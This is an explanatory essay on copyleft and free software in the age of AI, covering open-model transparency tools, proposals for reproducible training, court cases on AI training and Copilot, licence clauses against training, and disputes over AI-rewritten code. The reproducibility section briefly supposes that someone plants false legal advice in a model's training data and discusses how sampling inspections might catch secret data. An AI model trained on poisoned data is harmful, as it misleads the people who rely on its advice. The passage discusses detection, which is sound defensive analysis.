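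The groups that build fully open models depend on public money too. Apertus's developers trained it on a public supercomputer, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

### Are the data and code enough to study a model?

Reading Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens of training data at 250 words a minute would take one person about 34,000 years, so people have to search it instead. Ai2 provides a tool called OlmoTrace, which takes an answer from the model and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, so 43 comparisons are enough to find a phrase among 6 trillion entries.

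Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* somewhat overstates what OlmoTrace can do when it says that researchers can use it to trace a model's behaviour to specific training data. If the model tells a Belfast tenant something false and OlmoTrace finds the same sentence on an English council's website, that page is a likely source. But the model might have given the same answer without that page, and OlmoTrace would find no useful match for a false answer in entirely new words.

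When a model's training data is public, researchers can also count how often something appears in it and compare that with the model's performance. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues did this with GPT-J, a model from EleutherAI with 6 billion weights and public training data. They gave it simple arithmetic problems and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in the data. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often it had seen each number. GPT-J did much better with common numbers, and on some tasks its accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. This suggests that the model relied heavily on patterns it had seen rather than on a general method. Someone with only the weights could have found the mistakes, but couldn't have connected them to how often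 the numbers appeared in the data.

Common numbers may also be easier for other reasons, so counting can't prove what caused the mistakes. An experiment that changes the data is more convincing. Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI did one in 2023 with Pythia, a fully open family of models. They went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7 per cent of the training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping in tests and lost little of their general ability with language. With the chip assumed above, repeating this on the largest model they changed, which has 6.9 billion weights, would cost about $1,800, which universities can afford. They can't do such a study on GLM-5.3 because Z.ai hasn't released the training data.

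Researchers can't tell from the data and code alone how the weights produce an answer. Biderman's experiment identified a cause of the stereotyping, but not the calculation inside the model that turned pronouns into stereotypes. Researchers have to look for that calculation in the weights, which are also available for GLM-5.3.

Published data can also disappear. GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the Pile, a collection that included the text of nearly 200,000 books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the books taken offline, so anyone who wants to repeat these studies exactly must now find an old copy whose legality is doubtful.

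### Could reproducible training replace copyleft?

A user who downloads the weights and data of a fully open model still has to trust that the data produced the weights. Hatta's June 2026 proposal tries to remove the need for that trust. Hatta argues that copyleft worked because anyone with a program's source code could compile it and get the program. But if a company published a model's ingredients and left something out, nobody could easily tell.

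Free software developers already have a method for checking ordinary programs. Debian and other projects arrange their software so that independent people can compile the same source code and get exactly the same file, down to the last bit. If one person's file differs, somebody may have tampered with it. Hatta wants AI developers to do the same with training, and sets out seven requirements:

1. The developer lists every input exactly, including the data, the settings and the starting point for any random choices.
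2. The same inputs always give the same weights, or weights within a stated margin.
3. The developer specifies the chips and software versions, or supplies software that removes the differences between them.
4. Independent organisations repeat the training and publish fingerprints of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed record of every change.
6. Its modified versions remain reproducible too. Hatta admits that nobody knows how to guarantee this.
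7. The whole scheme has to be affordable, so it should start with small models.

If outsiders repeated Olmo 3's training and got the same 32 billion weights, they would know that the published data and code were enough to produce the model. Ai2 could not have added a secret dataset that made any difference, or altered the weights afterwards. They still wouldn't know whether the data was sound. If somebody had planted false legal advice in it, the repeated training would reproduce the damage, but people could at least find the false advice in the published files.

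One obstacle is that computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. AI chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over many training steps.

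Programmers can fix the order, but this slows the chips down. Hatta cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a Qwen model 1,000 times in a row, but the model lost about 61.5 per cent of its speed. Another team, SGLang, cut the loss to about 34 per cent. Both figures are for running a model. For training, Hatta cites a 2022 study that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, though they were far smaller than today's leading language models.

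The cost of repeating the training is harder to avoid. Hatta says it would be pointless at 2026 prices to demand this of most developers for a model with a trillion weights, and suggests that outsiders could repeat only parts of the training. Suppose a developer publishes 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, with everything needed to resume from each one, and inspectors repeat five of the 100 stretches of training, chosen at random. For the 70-billion-weight Apertus model, this would cost about $650,000 instead of $13 million. If the developer had used secret data in 20 of the stretches, the inspectors would have a 68 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them, but if it had used secret data in only one, the chance would be 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a large secret dataset than a small, carefully placed one.

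The data also has to be exactly the same. The OSI's standard of a "substantially equivalent" system isn't enough for this, and neither are scripts like those for Apertus if one of the public sources has changed.

Even if developers overcame all these obstacles, reproducible training would replace only part of copyleft. It would let users check where a model came from, which they need to do to study it or trust somebody else's copy. But copyleft also stops companies from taking away the next user's freedom. A company could take a reproducible model with a permissive licence, fine-tune it on secret data and offer the result only through its own servers. Hatta sees part of this problem and suggests that permissive licences for open models may need reconsidering. He also wants reproducibility to be compulsory for advanced AI in public services, defence and safety-critical medicine. Governments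 could make this a condition of purchase, regardless of the model's licence.

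## What happens to copyleft when AI learns from code and writes it?

Copyleft works through copyright, so a company can ignore the licence's conditions whenever copyright law lets it act without permission. AI may create more of these situations. A developer may not need a licence to train AI on copyleft works, AI-written code may have no copyright owner, and a company may be able to have AI write its own version of a copyleft program.

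### Does training on a copyleft work oblige a developer to share the model?

In early 2026 the FSF received a notice that Anthropic might owe it money. The notice concerned *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that three authors began in 2024 because the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. The books included *Free as in Freedom*, Williams's biography of Stallman. The FSF holds a copyright in it and publishes it under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft licence for manuals and other books.

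The FSF responded in March that it would rather have freedom than money. Its statement, quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, urged Anthropic to give every user the model and its complete training inputs, settings and source code. If the FSF took part in such a lawsuit and found its licence violated, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation". "Threatens" is a bit strong, since the FSF didn't announce a lawsuit and said it was a small organisation that had to pick its battles.

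A lawsuit would face a fair use defense, since American law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" in a summary reproduced in *anthropic ai decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025). Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

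Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over the pirated library. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains why Anthropic settled even though it had won on training. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which for 482,460 books comes to about $72 billion. Even at the minimum of $750 per book, damages would have been about $360 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, and AP (2026) reported in July that a judge had given final approval. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed.

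Alsup's ruling undercuts the FSF's claim because a licence can set conditions only on acts that need permission. If Anthropic may train on a book without asking anyone, it never has to accept the book's licence. To win users' freedom in court, the FSF would have to establish four things:

1. Anthropic needed permission to train on the book. Alsup held that it didn't.
2. The model is a copy or a changed version of the book. Models do memorise some passages, but a book of 100,000 words would make up only about one part in 100 million of a dataset the size of Apertus's.
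3. Anthropic distributes the model. Copyleft's duties apply when someone passes on copies, and Claude's users receive answers, not weights.
4. The court should order Anthropic to release the model instead of paying damages. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* calls it an open question whether any court would.

The part of the case that went against Anthropic doesn't help the FSF much either. The other authors could complain that Anthropic had taken their books without permission, but the FSF had already given everyone permission to copy *Free as in Freedom*.

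The FSF's statement is more convincing as a moral appeal. The FSF called sharing the model "the right thing to do" because it believes users should control their own computing, and that reason doesn't depend on who owns the copyright in a biography.

Alsup's decision doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court has since ruled the other way on different facts. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that it wasn't fair use for Ross, a start-up, to train a legal research tool on editorial material from Westlaw, an existing research service. The court reasoned that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, but lawyers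 expect others to test the reasoning on generative AI soon.

Free software developers could use that reasoning. A company might well have a coding assistant write a function instead of using a copyleft library that contains one, whereas nobody uses Claude as a substitute for a biography of Stallman. The developers would have more trouble showing a loss than Thomson Reuters did, since most of them don't sell copies. Those who charge companies for an exemption from the copyleft condition would have the best case.

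### The Copilot case

The best-known lawsuit over AI and free software hasn't settled the matter. In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on billions of lines of public code. Their complaint gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without their names, copyright notices or licence terms.

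The programmers who sued GitHub relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits removing copyright information, such as notices, from a work. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected this claim on 16 September. It held that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The court refused to consider the programmers' "input" theory of liability because they had forfeited it.

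Oddly, this means a programmer who copies someone's file and deletes the notice at the top may be liable under this section, while a company whose model prints the same lines without the notice may not be. But the ruling doesn't make the copied lines legal to use. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief on GitHub's side, concedes that AI-generated code can infringe copyright and that close similarity can be evidence that someone removed a notice. Its headline, which says the court "saves AI Training", overstates the decision, which concerns missing notices in Copilot's output and doesn't say whether training on copyleft code is fair use.

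The Electronic Frontier Foundation also sided with GitHub. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the ruling as a win for programmers because the opposite result would have created a new source of liability. Programmers also write code that resembles other people's, so they would have faced the same claims.

The programmers' complaint also includes two claims for breach of contract, which weren't part of this appeal. They matter for copyleft because a contract can impose duties that copyright law doesn't. The Software Freedom Conservancy makes a similar argument against Vizio, but Vizio needed a licence to sell televisions containing Linux. If training is fair use, an AI developer can argue that it never needed the programmers' licences and so never accepted them.

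### Can a licence forbid training?

Some developers have tried to add a rule about AI training to their software's terms. Remind, a calendar and reminder program, uses version 2 of the GPL, but its README file also forbids training a model on the source code unless all of the model's output is released under the same licence. It states that "anything that the model produces is a derived product of Remind".

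rfontana (2026), in *Is it free software?*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, leaned towards calling these terms nonfree and suggested that they might also conflict with the GPL itself. Other readers debated training bans in general. One argued that any such ban violates freedom 1, because feeding source code to a model is a way of studying it. Another agreed but added that the freedom belongs to the person doing the training, not to the AI. The second reader also thought a complete ban would violate freedom 3. Someone might train a small model on one program and publish the output under that program's own licence, which is what copyleft asks for, and the ban would still forbid it.

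Freedom 0 seems less relevant because it protects running the program, and a developer can train a model on Remind's source code without running Remind.

Remind's clause allows training on a condition, so it looks more like copyleft than the outright bans those readers discussed. If a model outputs 200 lines of Remind, the author can reasonably require those lines to stay under the GPL. But the clause also covers a birthday poem written by a model that was trained on Remind along with millions of other programs. The GPL doesn't cover unrelated work, and an author can't make a poem a derivative work by declaring it one in a README.

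Enforcement is a further problem. If training is fair use, the author can't rely on copyright and would need people to accept a contract before they see the code. As one LWN reader pointed out, free software developers have traditionally avoided such agreements.

### Can AI-written code carry a copyleft licence?

Copyright belongs to human authors. FSF Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (August 2026) explains that if nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, it is in the public domain, and nobody can attach licence terms to it, including copyleft.

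The analysis starts from the distinction between an idea and its expression. Anyone may make a film about lions that loosely follows *Hamlet*, but *The Lion King* is protected. People who write code by hand supply both the idea and the expression, while those who only tell a model what they want may supply only the idea. The US Copyright Office said in 1965 that the question was whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument", and it reaffirmed this view in January 2025. In a 2024 survey by the Council of the EU, most member states thought their existing law already dealt with the issue. They said work made wholly by a model has no copyright, but work made partly by a model may be protected if the human contribution was significant. FSFE lists the United Kingdom and Ireland as outliers. British law, for instance, treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated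 work as its author.

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Ohio, wants a program that assigns volunteers to shifts at a food bank. She describes it to an AI assistant, which writes 800 lines. She writes another 200 herself, for the rules about who may work with whom, and publishes the program under the GPL. A company wants to use it in a proprietary product.

| What the company copies | Does the GPL bind it? |
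|---|---|
| Only lines the assistant wrote from her description | Probably not, because they have no human author |
| Her 200 lines | Yes |
| The whole program | Yes, because it includes her lines |
| Assistant-written lines that closely match someone else's GPL program | Ruth can't enforce it, but the other author may be able to |

The company could therefore take the 800 lines, have its own assistant replace the other 200, and sell the result without source code. If Ruth had written all 1,000 lines by hand, the company would have had to replace all of them.

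Some people think it would be harmless for AI-written code to have no copyright. *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, a post on sicpers.info by a programmer named Graham, argues that nobody could then take away the freedom of the people who use the code. That is true of anyone who has the source code, but not of a company's customers who get only machine code. Stallman chose copyleft over the public domain for this reason.

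Copyleft applies more clearly when AI changes an existing copyleft program. In its June 2026 recommendations, the Software Freedom Conservancy points out that programmers usually give the assistant an existing program and ask it for a change. If that program is under a copyleft licence, any change they publish must be under the same licence, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The protection could still weaken over time. If AI replaced a fifth of a program's remaining human-written lines every year, about 11 per cent of the original lines would be left after ten years (0.8¹⁰). Programmers who edit and rearrange the new lines may gain some copyright in the result, but they would have to show what they contributed.

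The Conservancy's advice on keeping records might help with this, although the Conservancy gives other reasons for it. It asks contributors to disclose which AI system they used and to save their prompts and notes as if they were part of the source code. It also advises people to "Copyleft Everything" they make with AI. It reasons that every widely used coding model has learned from copyleft programs, so anyone who puts a permissive licence on the output has more to worry about if a court later finds that some of it was copied. This is a sensible precaution, but if FSFE is right, a copyleft notice on purely generated code has no legal force.

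### Can AI rewrite a program out of its licence?

Companies have long been able to avoid a copyleft licence by writing their own program that does the same job, because copyright protects a program's code and not its function. The movement can hardly object to this in principle, since GNU began as a rewrite of Unix.

The traditional way to do this safely is called a clean room. One team studies the old program and writes a description of what it does, without including any of its code. A second team, which has never seen the old program, writes a new one from the description. If the two programs look alike in places, the second team can show that it didn't copy.

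The dispute over chardet, a library that guesses which character set a text uses, concerned a rewrite without that separation. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a weaker form of copyleft that lets proprietary programs use a library but keeps the library itself free. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, released version 7.0 under the permissive MIT licence. He had made it with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code in about five days.

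Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because they had ample exposure to the old code. Blanchard admitted that he knew the old code well, but replied that he had started from an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on code under the GPL or LGPL. He had also run a plagiarism detector, which found that no file in the new version was more than about 1.3 per cent similar to its counterpart in the old one.

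Claude had very likely been trained on chardet, so neither the person giving the instructions nor the model writing the code was in the position of a clean-room team. The law doesn't require a clean room, which is a way of proving that nobody copied. A court would mainly ask whether the new version takes protected expression from the old one. Blanchard's figure is good evidence that it doesn't, though it can't rule out borrowing in the overall design.

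If the new version copies protected parts of the old one, the LGPL's copyleft terms still apply and the MIT licence is invalid. If it doesn't, copyleft no longer applies. The MIT licence is then valid if Blanchard contributed enough to count as the new version's author. If he contributed too little, the new version is in the public domain, and even the MIT licence's small requirement to keep the copyright notice has no force.

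The old version of chardet remains free under the LGPL, and anyone may continue developing it. The larger threat is that companies will have less reason to accept copyleft's terms. Suppose a company would pay $50,000 to keep its improvements to a GPL program secret. If a rewrite costs $300,000, the company will share the improvements whenever it distributes the program, as the licence requires. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, it will probably rewrite the program instead.

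Free software developers can use the same method to replace proprietary programs, and Graham warns that the movement will fall badly behind if it refuses to. But the method works better for rewriting free programs than proprietary ones. Someone rewriting a free program can give the AI its documentation and complete set of tests, and check the new version against them. The owner of a proprietary program usually keeps the tests secret along with the code, so developers have to work out a free replacement from how the program behaves.

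Large shared programs are probably safer than small libraries. Even if Linux's licence becomes easy to avoid, Torvalds's argument from self-interest still applies, because a company with a private substitute would have to maintain it alone.

### Should free software projects accept AI-written code?

The movement is divided over whether to use these tools at all. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a German non-profit association that hosts free software projects, voted to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning programs made mostly by prompting an AI. The vote was 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, and about half of the active members took part. In a separate vote, the members promised never to train AI on the projects Codeberg hosts.

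*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) bases Codeberg's position mainly on concerns other than copyright. It reports that AI companies' web crawlers slow the site down for everyone by requesting every page, including old versions of files that never changed. Some vibe-coded projects have one developer and almost no users but consume as much storage and computing time as Codeberg's largest community projects. Demand from AI companies has also raised hardware prices, and a drive that cost Codeberg €700 now costs €3,700. The paper's broader complaint is that people who can generate a program for a single use no longer share small tools, and that free software grew out of such sharing.

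The Conservancy is more permissive. It asks projects not to shun contributors who choose to use AI. It also supports projects that reject AI-written contributions, and calls it unconscionable for employers to order programmers to use AI. It says contributors who use AI should review and understand the code before they submit it, and should send unreviewed output only to places set aside for it.

liw, a free software developer who answered the recommendations one by one, found them far too accepting. liw compares AI to smoking, as a systemic problem that individual choice won't solve, and doubts that contributors will disclose their use of AI when doing so makes rejection more likely. liw also objects that the Conservancy considers only software freedom and leaves out the other harms: "Software freedom cannot survive if people don't."

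Graham opposes the bans and argues that they go against the four freedoms. He thinks that rejecting a change because its author used AI is as absurd as rejecting it because the author used a particular text editor. A general ban would even cover code written with Apertus, a model whose weights and training process are open. Graham also cites the early GNU programmers' use of proprietary Unix as a precedent for writing free software with proprietary tools.

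The bans may be unwise, but they don't violate the four freedoms. Anyone may still change the program with whatever tools they like and publish the result. The freedoms have never required a project to accept a contribution, or a host to store one. Graham partly concedes this when he predicts that people whose changes are rejected will publish rival versions. They can do that only because they still have the freedoms.

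The comparison with text editors also ignores the objection that Matt Campbell, a programmer who replied to the post, considers the most thoughtful. Unlike a text editor, a model is trained on a great deal of other people's code, usually without regard to the licences, so a project that wants to be certain of its legal position has a reason to refuse the output. Graham answered that free software set out to subvert copyright. Campbell replied that copyright hasn't been subverted if powerful companies can ignore it while everyone else has to obey.

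Graham wants projects to judge every contribution by its quality, using automated checks, and ignore how its author made it. This would be fairer to programmers who use AI carefully. But automated checks can't catch everything, and a volunteer still has to read whatever passes them. An AI can produce plausible changes much faster than volunteers can read them, so a small project may have to refuse all AI-written changes to keep up.
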